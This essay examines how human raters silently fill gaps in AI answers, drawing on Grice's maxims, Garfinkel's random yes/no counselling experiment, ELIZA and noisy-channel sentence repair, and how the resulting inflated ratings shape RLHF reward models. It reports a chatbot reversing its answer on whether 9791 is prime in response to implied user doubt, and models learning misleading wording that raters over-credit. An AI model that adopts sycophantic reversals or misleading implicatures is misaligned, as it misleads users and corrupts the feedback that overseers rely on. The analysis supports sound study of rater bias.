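# How human graders' conversational inferences repair flawed AI answers

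## How listeners read more into an answer than it says

Companies that build language models pay raters to score the models' answers or choose between them, then train the models to produce more of what the raters preferred. To score an answer, a rater must first understand it, which takes more than decoding the words. Readers also repair what they read, filling gaps and correcting slips, usually without noticing that they have added anything. A rater who repairs an answer and then scores the repaired version gives the model credit for something it did not write. Whether raters do this, and how much it raises their ratings, is partly a question about machine learning, but the best-developed relevant ideas come from the philosophy of language.

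In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot which train reaches Leeds before nine. The model replies, "The 7:15 is a popular choice." A rater takes this to mean that the 7:15 arrives in time and marks the reply as good, but the reply contains no arrival time. The answer as written is only what the text states, here that many people take the 7:15. The answer as read also includes everything the reader inferred, here that the train arrives before nine.

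### Grice's principle and maxims

The standard account of why the rater adds the arrival time comes from lectures the philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that talk is normally a cooperative effort, in which speakers contribute what the conversation needs at that point, given its accepted purpose. He called this the cooperative principle, and meant it as ordinary practical reason rather than a rule of grammar. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice placed four groups of maxims under the principle, and listeners rely on each of them when an answer looks odd.

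Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Suppose someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and hears, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too vague for planning a visit. The listener assumes the speaker would have named the town if possible, and concludes that the speaker does not know it.

Under the maxim of Quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Listeners usually assume, without thinking about it, that a person who answers has some grounds for the answer. They notice the maxim when a speaker openly breaks it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, a dispatcher asks a truck driver about the weather, and the driver, stuck in a blizzard, replies that it is lovely. A dispatcher who knows about the blizzard understands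 the driver to mean that the weather is terrible.

The maxim of relation is a single instruction, to be relevant. In an example from Davies (2000), a person asks whether there is another pint of milk and is told, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." Taken literally, the reply has nothing to do with milk, but any competent speaker of English gathers that the milk has run out and that more is on its way.

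Manner covers whether a speaker is clear, brief, orderly and unambiguous. Suppose someone asks a critic whether Miss X sang, and the critic answers that she "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score". The listener infers that the singing was dreadful, because the critic could have said "yes" but went to such trouble to avoid the word "sang".

In each case the listener arrives at an implicature, Grice's term for something that a speaker conveys without stating it. Grice also gave a general pattern for working one out. Put the chatbot in the speaker's place, and the pattern runs like this for the train to Leeds:

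1. The speaker has stated that the 7:15 is a popular choice.
2. The user asked about arriving before nine, and popularity alone does not settle that.
3. Nothing suggests that the speaker has stopped trying to help.
4. Naming the 7:15 would help only if the speaker thought that it arrives before nine.
5. The speaker knows that the user can see this, and has done nothing to block the conclusion.
6. So the speaker means, or is at least willing to let the user think, that the 7:15 arrives before nine.

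Hardly anyone goes through these steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that recognising what a speaker means is commonly "automatic and effortless", and its entry *Paul Grice* adds that people are mostly unaware of processing implicatures. Grice required only that an argument of this kind could replace the intuition. The speed matters for ratings because a rater who understands the reply without reasoning through the six steps has no warning that the arrival time was an addition.

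A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. "The 7:15 is a popular choice, but I don't know when it gets in" is consistent, and it leaves the user no reason to expect an arrival before nine. By contrast, "The 7:15 gets in at 8:40, but it doesn't get in before nine" is a contradiction, because the first half states the arrival time. In an overview of Grice's theory, Bottyan argued that of the six features Grice ascribed to implicatures, only cancellability works as a practical test. Cancellability also suggests an experiment on raters. If adding a cancelling clause to an answer sharply lowers its rating, the rater was probably giving credit for the implicature, though some of the drop could come from the admission of ignorance itself.

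Step 4 is hard to apply to a language model because it depends on what the speaker thinks, and people dispute whether a language model thinks anything in the sense that Grice needed. That dispute need not be settled here, because a listener's inference is separate from a speaker's implicature, which is something the speaker means by their words. Inferring only requires the listener to come to believe something, so a rater can infer an arrival time that nobody meant to convey.

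The reliability of such an inference depends on how the speaker chooses words. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) describe a family of formal models in which listeners reason about the most likely explanation of what a speaker did. The probabilistic version can be applied to the train example with invented numbers. Suppose the rater initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the 7:15 arrives by nine. A helpful speaker would mention the 7:15 with probability 0.6 if it arrives in time and 0.05 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the rater should now be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.025), or about 92%, sure that the train is early enough. Now suppose instead that the speaker names whatever train comes up most often in text about Leeds, and would mention the 7:15 with probability 0.3 in either case. Then the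 same reply carries no information about whether the train arrives in time, and the rater should stay at 50%.

One well-known weakness of Grice's theory that bears on raters is that it generates too many implicatures. People who hear "Some athletes smoke" usually infer that not all athletes do. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning would also imply that it is not the case that several do, which almost nobody infers. The train reply also supports more than one inference. A reader could keep the assumption that the speaker is being helpful by supposing that the speaker doesn't know the arrival times and is offering popularity as the next best thing. Two raters may well add different things to the same answer, each believing they have only read it.

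People draw implicatures even where nobody expects cooperation. A defendant who is asked about being in the bank on the day of the robbery might answer, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." This implies an alibi without stating one, and the defendant may be hoping that the jury will believe it. If suspicion does not reliably prevent this inference in a courtroom, there is no strong reason to think that telling raters to be critical will prevent it.

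### How a rating changes the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses raters' preferences to change a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a question with an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard, on about 33,000 questions and instructions, and raters ranked four to nine answers to each.

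The usual reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and a rater picks A over B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's reward, and the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between the two rewards counts. If both go up by the same amount, the probability does not move.

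Suppose a rater compares A, the reply about the popular 7:15, with B, "Several trains run to Leeds each morning." As written, neither gives the user a train that arrives before nine, so both get a reward of 0, and the formula gives a probability of σ(0), or 50%, that the rater chooses A. But the rater repairs A by supplying the arrival time, and scores the answer as read. If the added information is worth one point, the probability of choosing A rises to σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. Each point of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, whatever the starting odds, so it is not equivalent to a star on a five-star scale. The extra point is inflation, the amount by which a rating of the answer as read exceeds the rating that the answer as written deserves.

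The reward model receives the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the rater's interpretation of the answers. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the best fit puts A's reward above B's by ln(73/27), or about one point, and training ties that difference to A's wording. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward as representing whatever aspects of a response the annotator is using. Those would include an arrival time that the annotator inferred but the response never stated.

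Training then favors the higher-scoring reply. Lambert gives the objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of distance from the starting model. When A scores one point higher than B, the optimum multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(1/β). With β at 0.5, a model that began by producing the two replies equally often would end up producing A about 7.4 times as often as B.

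Repair also makes graders prefer a proper answer less often. If "The 7:15 gets in at 8:40" has a reward of 2, it should win 88% of the time against A as written, but it wins only 73% of the time against A as graders read it. The model still learns that stating the time is better, but less strongly than it should.

Human choices are no longer the only source of such signals. The November 2026 version of Lambert's book treats RLHF as one part of a longer process. Developers also train models on mathematics and code, using programs that check the answers and reward correct ones. They also use autoraters, language models that stand in for human raters, sometimes with a written list of criteria for each question. Price explains much of this, since one human preference costs a dollar or more and an autorater's judgment costs less than a cent. Yet Lambert reports that leading laboratories still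 treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some research favours sending the hard cases to people and the rest to autoraters. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the exact mix. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has less noise and more bias. This is fair if raters' mistakes are random. But if most readers draw the same inference from the same words, they will repair flawed answers in the same way, and the resulting errors will be a bias in human data too.

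An automatic check would catch the train reply, because a program looking for an arrival time to compare with the timetable would find none. It is less clear that an autorater would do better than a person. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested language models on 520 questions about what speakers meant by irony, metaphor, indirect requests and similar language. GPT-4o, now an old model, was given a short summary of Grice's theory in its instructions and scored higher than people had. So autoraters have long been able to draw implicatures, which is the ability that repair requires. However, the experiment did not involve grading, and a model that draws implicatures in a comprehension test might not do so while scoring.

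### Four explanations of a rating that is too high

A generous rating alone does not show that the rater repaired the answer. At least three other things could produce such a rating, so evidence for repair is useful only to the extent that it rules them out.

When raters repair an answer, they are mistaken about what the text contains. A rater asked afterwards what the reply said might honestly report that it gave a train arriving before nine, when it didn't. Repair can happen through implicature or through what psycholinguists call noisy-channel inference, in which the reader silently corrects a garbled sentence.

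A rater can also miss an error. Suppose the model had written "The 7:15 gets in at 8:40" when the train arrives at 9:20. A rater who accepts this has added nothing to the text, which states the falsehood explicitly. The rater either did not check it or did not know enough to doubt it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that preference labels are judgments people form under time pressure and possible ambiguity, not ground truth.

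Raters may also like an answer for its style, because it is long, neatly laid out, flattering or confident. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy among the known biases of preference data, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A rater swayed by style could agree that the train reply gives no arrival time and still prefer it because it sounds as if someone who knows the line wrote it.

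Finally, leniency is a grader's tendency to score work higher than other graders do, whatever its content. In studies of how students' work is marked, researchers estimate leniency by comparing graders with one another. A lenient grader gives the train reply four out of five and would have given B four as well.

The four come apart when something changes:

| Explanation | What should bring the rating down | What should make little difference |
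|---|---|---|
| Repair | A clause that cancels the inference, or a request to point to the words that answer the question | A timetable showing that the 7:15 does arrive before nine |
| Missed error | More time, more expertise, or a timetable showing that the stated time is wrong | Asking the rater to repeat what the reply stated |
| Style | The same content in plain or hesitant wording | A request to point to the words that answer the question |
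| Leniency | A stricter grader | Any change to the answer's content |

Leniency is the easiest explanation to exclude, at least when the same rater compares two answers. If the rater adds the same amount c to every score, the difference between the answers stays the same, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. Leniency can therefore inflate marks out of five without changing which answer the rater scores higher.

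Repair and missed error are much harder to distinguish, because haste may encourage both. A rater who skims is less likely to notice that a time is wrong or that no time is given. The clearest way to separate the two is to ask raters what the answer stated and then whether that is true. A wrong reply to the first question indicates repair, and a wrong reply to the second indicates a missed error. Studies of ratings seldom include the first question, so much of the evidence on inflated ratings fits either explanation.

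Raters could prefer a confident answer simply because they like the style. Confident wording could also strengthen their assumption, under Grice's maxim of Quality, that the speaker has good evidence, and so prompt them to repair the answer by supplying that evidence themselves. Either effect could produce a difference in ratings between a confident and a hesitant version of the same answer, so the difference alone does not show which one occurred.

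### When supplied meaning is fair credit

Raters are not always wrong to read more into an answer than it says. Conversation works because people leave some things unsaid, and a rater who refused to draw any inference would judge an answer's usefulness poorly. Raters can fairly credit an answer for what they infer from it, as long as the inference is true and the intended user would also make it.

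Suppose the 7:15 gets in at 8:40 and the user would naturally take the reply as a recommendation. The user then catches a suitable train, and the reply deserves the extra point even though it never states the arrival time. The score isn't inflated, because an answer as written deserves credit for the true things its intended reader will infer from it.

Now suppose the train gets in at 9:20. The user draws the same inference and misses the appointment. Grice noted that what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implicates is false. Here, the 7:15 may be as popular as the reply claims, and a fact-checker who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong. But the reply is worse than an empty one because it misleads the user. If it deserves a reward of −1 and a rater gives it 1, a reply that should beat B 27% of the time will beat it 73% of the time.

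The addition can also fail by being true but known only to the rater. A rater who commutes to Leeds may know that the 7:15 arrives at 8:40, while the user is a visitor who would still have to ask when it gets in. In Grice's account, the background knowledge that supports an implicature has to be available to both parties, and both have to know or assume that it is. The visitor doesn't have the commuter's knowledge, so the credit for the arrival time belongs to the rater, not the reply.

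The first condition is hard to apply because users differ and nobody can be sure what a given user would infer. One could ask a sample of users what they took the reply to mean, although this costs more than asking a single rater for a score. Grading only what the text states would avoid this problem but teach models to spell out everything, and preference data already leans towards long answers. Strict grading wouldn't lengthen the answer in the train case, since "The 7:15 gets in at 8:40" takes no more words than the reply about popularity. The charitable rater is the better judge when the missing material would take a paragraph to state and every intended reader could supply it correctly.

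## Random answers read as advice in Garfinkel's counselling experiment

In the 1950s, the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel ran an experiment in which students asked about their personal problems and heard only "yes" or "no", in an order he had chosen before they asked anything. The students took these answers as advice, though they had far less to work with than a rater who fills in the arrival time of the 7:15 after reading a sentence about a train.

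Garfinkel described the experiment in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, a paper for a 1959 sociology congress. Editors published the full paper sixty years later (Garfinkel, 2019). Garfinkel used the experiment again in chapter 3 of his book *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967).

### Ten students and a fixed list of answers

Ten undergraduates took part in what they believed was psychiatric research into new ways of giving advice. Each met an experimenter who posed as a student counsellor in training. The student described a serious problem and then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. The counsellor listened from the next room over an intercom and replied after a standard pause. After each reply, the student pulled out a wall plug so that the counsellor could not hear, and recorded a comment. Garfinkel had taken the answers from a table of random numbers. About half the answers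 were yes, and students who asked the same number of questions got the same list.

Garfinkel printed two of the transcripts. One student was Jewish and dating a non-Jewish girl, and he suspected that his father disliked it. The other was doing badly in physics and wondered about changing to mathematics. Both students received the same first nine answers.

| Answer | Student with the disapproving father | Student doing badly in physics |
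|---|---|---|
| No | Should I go on dating her? | Should I change my major? |
| Yes | Should I talk to my father again? | Can I get a physics degree if I must pass nuclear physics? |
| Yes | Should I date her if he agrees but doesn't seem to mean it? | Can I improve my study habits? |
| Yes | Should my mother talk to him? | Do I have enough incentive? |
| No | Should I tell the girl about the trouble at home? | Can I study successfully at home? |
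| No | If we marry, is it fair to ask her to convert? | Should I study at college in the evenings? |
| Yes | Should we raise children in a neutral religion? | Should I study in the campus library? |
| No | Should we move away from our parents? | Can I develop good enough study habits? |
| No | Should we tell the children about our difference, or let them think we always shared a religion? | Can I still get a physics degree? |

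All ten students got through the list without trouble. The physics student heard that he could improve his habits and get his degree, and a few questions later that he could do neither. He accepted the later answers. After twelve questions, he took the answers to mean that he should leave college and take a commission in the Air Force, though he could not see how he would get one without a degree.

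The other student heard that he should stop seeing the girl, and then that he should keep seeing her even if his father's consent was insincere. This surprised him, and he supposed the counsellor did not know what his father was like. The question about the children offered two alternatives, so "no" was not a sensible answer. The student took it as advice to tell them and said he rather agreed, because the children would be bound to find out and ought to know.

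Other students explained contradictions by deciding that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had changed his mind. Some blamed their own phrasing, or waited for a later answer to clarify an earlier one. Garfinkel found that students also very commonly credited the counsellor with their own words. When the physics student asked about studying at college in the evenings, the counsellor said only that his answer was no. The student commented, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study." In the terms used for the train to Leeds, the answer as written was only "no", which the student read as a recommendation by filling in the words of the question.

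Some students suspected a trick but were reluctant to act on the suspicion, which faded when the answers made sense. Suspicion was least likely to last when the answers agreed with what the student already thought. Many of the suspicious students saw the sense of an answer "anyway", so suspicion did not always stop the repair. When the experimenters explained the deception, the students were mortified, and most revised their opinion of the procedure to stress its faults. This looks like the effect of a cancelling clause, in that the advice lost its value once the students knew that nobody had considered their questions. Annoyance at being tricked would also lower their opinion.

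Garfinkel collected no scores, so only the transcripts indicate how highly the students rated the advice. The student with the disapproving father called the answers helpful as a whole and said that most matched what he would have told himself. In his comments along the way, he more or less accepted five of the ten answers, including the one about the children, which he had reinterpreted. Two others surprised him, one stumped him, one he doubted and one he merely found interesting. Coin tosses would also match a person's own answers about half the time, so chance could explain the five he accepted. But he also found reasons for some of the answers he had not expected, and his final verdict was more favourable than his earlier comments.

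One student's summary is weak evidence that repair inflates scores, and politeness towards a trainee could explain it. A proper test would need a second group, whose counsellor listened to the problem and answered yes or no sincerely, and scores from both groups. If the scores were about equal, the students would be giving random answers as much credit as real ones. Garfinkel ran no such comparison. He also asked for a comment after every answer, which pushed the students to find something in it, whereas a rater working through a queue of comparisons may not try. His ten students show that people can fluently repair answers with almost no content, but the experiment has no data on whether the repair raises a score.

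### The documentary method of interpretation

Garfinkel called what the students were doing the documentary method of interpretation, a phrase he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats something they see or hear as a "document" of a pattern behind it, then uses their beliefs about the pattern to interpret what they see or hear next.

The student with the disapproving father assumed from the start that a sensible adviser was considering his case. When he was told to stop dating the girl, he guessed that the adviser could see trouble ahead with his father. When he was told to talk to his father, he took this as a suggestion to bring that trouble into the open. He was then surprised to be told to date her anyway. Instead of concluding that there was no sensible adviser, he supposed that the adviser did not know his father well. He used each answer to revise his idea of what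 the adviser was thinking, and used that idea to reinterpret the answers, including earlier ones.

The inference about the train relied on Grice's cooperative principle and concerned a single reply. Garfinkel's students interpreted a series of replies, and they could wait for a later reply before deciding what an earlier one meant. No single reply could refute the pattern a student saw, because the student could always revise the pattern to fit.

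According to Garfinkel, the students judged whether the advice was true as they made it sound normal. They accepted it if it fitted what any reasonable person knows about fathers, marriages and colleges. A rater who judges a long answer by its coherence runs the same risk. If an early paragraph has persuaded the rater that the model is reliable on the subject, the rater may assume that a missing step later on was left out for brevity, as an expert might do, and fill it in, so that part of the answer's coherence comes from the rater.

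### From the counsellor to ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The program searched the user's text for keywords and returned a stored response for the highest-ranked one. In its best-known script, DOCTOR, it responded to the word "mother" with a question about the user's family. If it found no keyword, it could reply with a phrase like "Please go on." The script imitated a therapist who lets the patient do the talking, and who can therefore appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming incompetent. Garfinkel's cover story had given his counsellor a similar advantage.

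Weizenbaum wanted to show how shallow conversation with a machine was. Instead, some users believed ELIZA understood them, and office workers who knew it was a program asked for time alone with it. Weizenbaum thought they were deluded. Others later called this the ELIZA effect.

Garfinkel disagreed with the diagnosis. In *Machine Down*, Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) reconstructed his views from his unpublished papers and recordings. At Harvard in 1967 and 1968, he discussed ELIZA with Weizenbaum's collaborators and told them that the program supplied only half of each exchange. To understand what it was doing, they also had to consider the user, whom he called "the other violinist". In 1969, at UCLA, he and a student, William Korn, wrote scripts for a similar program called LYRIC. Some of the scripts chose replies at random, as the counselling experiment had. In other runs, Garfinkel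 tried to make the conversation fail, and was pleased when the screen displayed "Machine Down", because a breakdown exposed the work that users normally do unnoticed. The project seems to have ended when a grant application failed. Only fifteen runs survive, which record Garfinkel's ideas but are too few to show how ordinary users behaved.

Garfinkel held that people treat a conversational partner as competent until the partner shows otherwise. Eisenmann and colleagues point out that people do not keep repairing a partner's failures forever. After several failures, they may stop treating a machine as competent at all. Raters might then be generous to an answer with one gap and disproportionately harsh on an answer with five.

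Eisenmann and colleagues also report that people in Garfinkel's yes-or-no experiments were often more satisfied with random answers, which Garfinkel attributed to the extra work they had put in. If that is right, repair would inflate ratings directly, because working on a poor answer would make it seem better. But the 1959 account gives neither satisfaction scores nor a comparison group with genuine answers, so the claim is only a hypothesis worth testing on raters.

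### Repairing a calculator

The sociologist Harry Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, extended the point to machines in general. When someone mutters, listeners use the context to fill in what they missed, and Collins argues that people do the same for computers without noticing. His example is a man 69 inches tall who converts his height to centimetres by multiplying 69 by 2.54 on a calculator, which gives 175.26. Height varies by more than a tenth of a millimetre with breathing and hair, so the man reads the result as 175. He then says the calculator is better at arithmetic than he is, forgetting that he did the rounding.

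The calculator arguably made no mistake, since the man asked for a product and got the right one. Collins argues that knowing how far to round is part of being good at arithmetic, and that the calculator lacks this skill. Both views are reasonable, but they assume different tasks. If the task was to multiply, full marks are fair. If it was to state a height, the user finished the job, and a score that ignores this is inflated. Raters face the same choice whenever the instructions don't make clear what counts as a complete answer.

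In 2021, Collins thought that people repaired what machines produced and that machines could not do the same for people. He included ELIZA, Siri and the calculator alike among the machines that could not. This part of his argument now looks weak, given that GPT-4o outscored people on questions about implied meaning. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepted that language models come much closer than earlier systems to learning a language as people do, and worried more about their fluency. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One had a faulty title and date, one seemed not to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books. A reader who believed that list would be missing its errors rather than repairing them.

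### Users who fix the trouble openly

People also deal with misunderstandings out loud, with remarks like "No, I meant the bottle." This is conversational repair, and unlike silent repair, it appears in the transcript. Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, used it to argue that chatbots depend on their users to fix problems in a conversation. They held short conversations with GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its mistakes don't show what current models get wrong.

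In one conversation, Pütz and Esposito wrote, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." The bot offered sympathy about the violin. They then tried several versions of the next message. When they said outright that the bottle had broken and not the violin, the bot apologised and described the accident correctly. When they wrote only that "the other thing" had broken and left pieces of glass, it also apologised but wrongly said that someone had dropped the bottle. When they just mentioned the glass and didn't correct the bot, it switched from the violin to the bottle without acknowledging the change.

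Pütz and Esposito conclude that the bot took part in conversational repair without understanding what needed fixing, and that when it got the accident right, it was lucky in the wording it was given. The evidence is suggestive but small. They print only one reply to each wording, and chatbots can give different replies to the same message, so some of the variation may not come from the wording. They also did not test the vaguer corrections on people.

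GPT-3.5 could also repair its users' language. In a question about people's heights, Pütz and Esposito misspelt "Charles" as "Chalres" and changed "Mandy" to "Mandi" halfway through. The bot restored Charles and treated Mandi as Mandy without comment. But when given "Zara" and then "Sara", it replied that it had no information about Sara. A person might have asked whether the two were the same, but the bot never asked, so users had to find any misunderstanding themselves.

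In Pütz and Esposito's last example, a user asked a bot whether 9791 is a prime number. The bot replied that it is not, because it is divisible by 97 and 101, "as 97 * 101 = 9797". The multiplication is correct, but 9797 is a different number, and 9791 is prime. When the user asked whether it was sure, the bot apologised and said that 9791 is prime. When the user asked whether it was sure now, it went back to its first answer, with the same irrelevant product. Later it returned to the right answer and kept to it. The user's two questions contained no mathematics, and Pütz and Esposito think that the bot was responding to the doubt they implied.

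They already knew the answer and tested nobody else, so the exchange doesn't show that readers are fooled. It would still make a good test, because raters who accept the first reply could be asked what product it gave. A rater who remembers 9791 has repaired the text by reading the number the argument needed. A rater who correctly remembers 9797 but still thinks it settles the matter has missed an error.

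Conversational repair can also mislead a rater about what the model understood. Suppose the rater sees only the bot's last message about the violin, which correctly describes a broken bottle. The text deserves a good score, but if the rater takes it as evidence that the model understood the accident, the rater credits the model with a correction that the user made.

### Whose meaning counts

Pütz and Esposito take their idea of communication from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication happens when a receiver uses a message to form their own thoughts, which always differ from the sender's. The sender may even be a machine that has no thoughts. On this view, Garfinkel's student did what every listener does and added nothing improper to "no", because the word had no finished meaning before he understood it. Garfinkel similarly held that two parties produce meaning together,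 turn by turn, so that the sense people found in ELIZA's replies was real and the users were not deluded.

Weizenbaum and Collins could grant that the meaning is real and still object that listeners credit the machine for meaning they supplied themselves. Pütz and Esposito come close to agreeing, since they call a chatbot's performance "parasitic" on its user's intelligence. The two sides largely agree about what happens in these conversations but disagree about whether it is a mistake.

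Reading sense into an answer can mislead a rater, as a detail in the first transcript shows. The student began by asking whether he should continue or stop dating the girl, then rephrased the question positively and asked whether he should continue. He heard "no". If he had asked whether he should stop, he would have heard "no" again and taken away the opposite advice, because his situation had no influence on the answer. Good advice would have changed with the problem, but the student couldn't check whether this advice did from one conversation.

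The same dispute arises over implicature. On Grice's account, words cannot carry an implicature if nobody means anything by them, and the counsellor's answers come close to that. The experimenter did intend the student to hear advice, but he had no reason connected with the girl for saying "no" rather than "yes". So he implicated nothing about her, and the student only inferred the advice.

One can also base implicature on what a competent reader is entitled to conclude from the words in their setting, whatever produced them. Suppose an automatic departure board shows the 7:15 to Leeds at platform 4, and a passenger finds platform 4 closed. The passenger has a fair complaint, although nobody typed the entry. A follower of Grice can answer that the implicature still depends on an intention, because the railway's staff set up the board so that passengers would draw such conclusions.

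A chatbot trained on ratings falls between the board and the counsellor. Nobody at the company decided that "The 7:15 is a popular choice" should convey an early arrival. But if raters preferred that reply because they inferred an early arrival, their inference led training to make the wording more common, whereas the counsellor's "no" came from a table of random numbers. That is some reason to say the reply implies an early arrival, even if no speaker meant it. The implication still isn't evidence that the train arrives early, because the raters' approval would have had the same effect on the model if the train got in at 9:20.

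## How readers correct faulty sentences without noticing

Garfinkel's students made sense of answers that had almost no content. Readers also make much smaller repairs, to sentences with one missing or wrong word, and psychologists have measured these more precisely. For example, people who read "the mother gave the candle the daughter" often understand that the daughter received the candle, although the sentence literally says that the candle received the daughter.

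### Recovering the message from a garbled sentence

Psycholinguists explain the candle sentence by noisy-channel inference. The reader treats the words as a possibly garbled version of what the writer meant, and recovers the likeliest message. The garbling can come from the writer, the surroundings or the reader, and *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025) counts lapses of attention among its causes. Write m for a message and u for the utterance, the words that reach the reader. Bayes' rule then gives

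P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) P(m).

P(m) is the prior, the probability that a writer would want to convey m. P(u | m) is the probability that a writer who meant m would end up writing u. Multiplying the two for each candidate message, then dividing by the sum of these products, gives the probability that the writer of u meant that message. According to the theory, people's interpretations roughly match the results of this calculation, even though nobody does it while reading.

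With invented numbers, give the literal message, in which the candle receives the daughter, a prior of 0.001, and the sensible message 0.999. A writer who means the literal message produces exactly these words with probability 0.95. A writer who means the sensible one leaves out "to" with probability 0.01. Then

literal: 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095

sensible: 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999

and the sensible reading has a probability of 0.00999 / 0.01094, or about 91%. Leaving out "to" is rare, but giving a daughter to a candle is rarer.

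The same calculation works for an AI answer with one wrong word. If a user asks where to keep unopened insulin, a model might reply, "Keep it in the freezer until you need it." Insulin should go in the fridge, because freezing ruins it. A pharmacist rating the answer might give a prior of 0.999 that "fridge" was meant. If a writer who means "fridge" writes "freezer" 1% of the time, and a writer who means "freezer" writes it 95% of the time, the pharmacist should be 91% sure that the answer means the fridge. A newly diagnosed patient may think the two places equally likely, and so should be 99% sure that it means the freezer. The pharmacist could therefore give a good mark for advice that the patient would not get from the answer. Although the pharmacist's inference is correct, the credit is unfair because the intended user would not make that inference.

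The 1% slip rate is doubtful because language models seldom make typing slips. A model that writes "freezer" has more likely made a false claim than mistyped a true one. If the slip rate is 1 in 10,000, the pharmacist's confidence in "fridge" should drop from 91% to just under 10%. People do adjust for the speaker in some cases. Wu and Cai note in *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) that people repair the candle sentence more often when they hear it in a foreign accent.

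### What makes readers repair more or less

In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (2013), Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi tested whether people's misreadings follow the formula. They gave people implausible sentences, each with a comprehension question. After "The oven cleaned the grandmother", for example, they asked whether someone or something had cleaned the grandmother. Readers who answered no had repaired the sentence instead of taking it literally. Because the question was about the event and not the wording, readers could reveal a repair without having noticed an error.

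Readers repaired a sentence more often when fewer changes would make it sensible. The candle sentence needs one more word, whereas the oven sentence needs two to become "The oven was cleaned by the grandmother". Readers also restored a missing word more readily than they discarded an extra one. The formula predicts this because a writer can drop only one of the few words in the sentence but could mistakenly add almost any word in the language, so any particular addition is improbable.

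Readers also repaired a sentence more often when other sentences contained grammatical slips, and less often when many of the sentences were absurd. In the candle example, a reader who has come to expect absurdity might raise the prior probability of the literal reading from 0.001 to 0.1, which lowers the probability of the sensible reading from 91% to 9%. Similarly, a rater should be more likely to repair an answer after reading several with typing errors, and less likely after reading several with ridiculous claims.

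Readers learn which kinds of errors to expect. In *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues (2018) asked people to retype 95 sentences, described as transcripts of speech that might contain errors, and to change anything they thought the speaker had not intended. Twenty of the sentences differed between five groups. One group saw sentences with dropped words, as in "rescued by the fireman in the nick time". The others saw added words, words that had swapped places, a mixture of all three errors, or no errors. Every group also got 15 test sentences such as "The bat swung the player", which a reader can fix by swapping the nouns or by adding words ("The bat was swung by the player").

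The experiment had 293 participants, and a repeat had 880. In the repeat, readers who had seen dropped words had about 3.8 times the odds of fixing a test sentence by adding words, compared with readers who had seen the mixture. Readers who had seen swapped words had about 2.3 times the odds of fixing one by swapping. Seeing added words did not reliably lead readers to fix sentences by removing words, which was uncommon in every group. A rater who has marked hundreds of answers from a model that tends to leave out units might similarly start to fill them in. This would help the rater understand the answers but make the marks less accurate, because a user who sees only one answer can't learn the same pattern.

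Ryskin and colleagues asked participants to correct sentences explicitly. They assume, but do not show, that the same expectations govern the corrections readers make silently. In the repeat experiment, participants changed at least 93% of the test sentences, so people looking for garbled wording can usually find it.

Researchers disagree about when the silent repairs happen. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025) reports that some think people misinterpret a faulty sentence, while others think people understand it correctly but go wrong when answering a question about it. If the second group is right, a rater may have understood the faulty sentence as written and could still mark it down. But some evidence suggests that people make repairs while reading. In an eye-movement experiment that Ryskin and colleagues describe, people read "The coach smiled at the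 player tossed the ball", and their eyes moved as if they thought "at" might have been "and". Roger Levy, a linguist who worked on that experiment, says in Medical Xpress' *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life* (2013) that comprehension always involves correcting errors and that "most of the time we don't even notice it".

### The Moses illusion

Asked how many of each animal Moses brought onto the Ark, people usually answer "two", although they know that the man in the story was Noah. In a 1981 study, Erickson and Mattson showed people a series of questions for five seconds each and separately checked whether they knew the facts. Those who did still answered 52% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. Only four questions were faulty, so this average depends heavily on the choice of questions. According to an article on Brewminate, the figure for the Moses question was 80%, even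 though Erickson and Mattson had warned participants about faulty questions and shown them an example.

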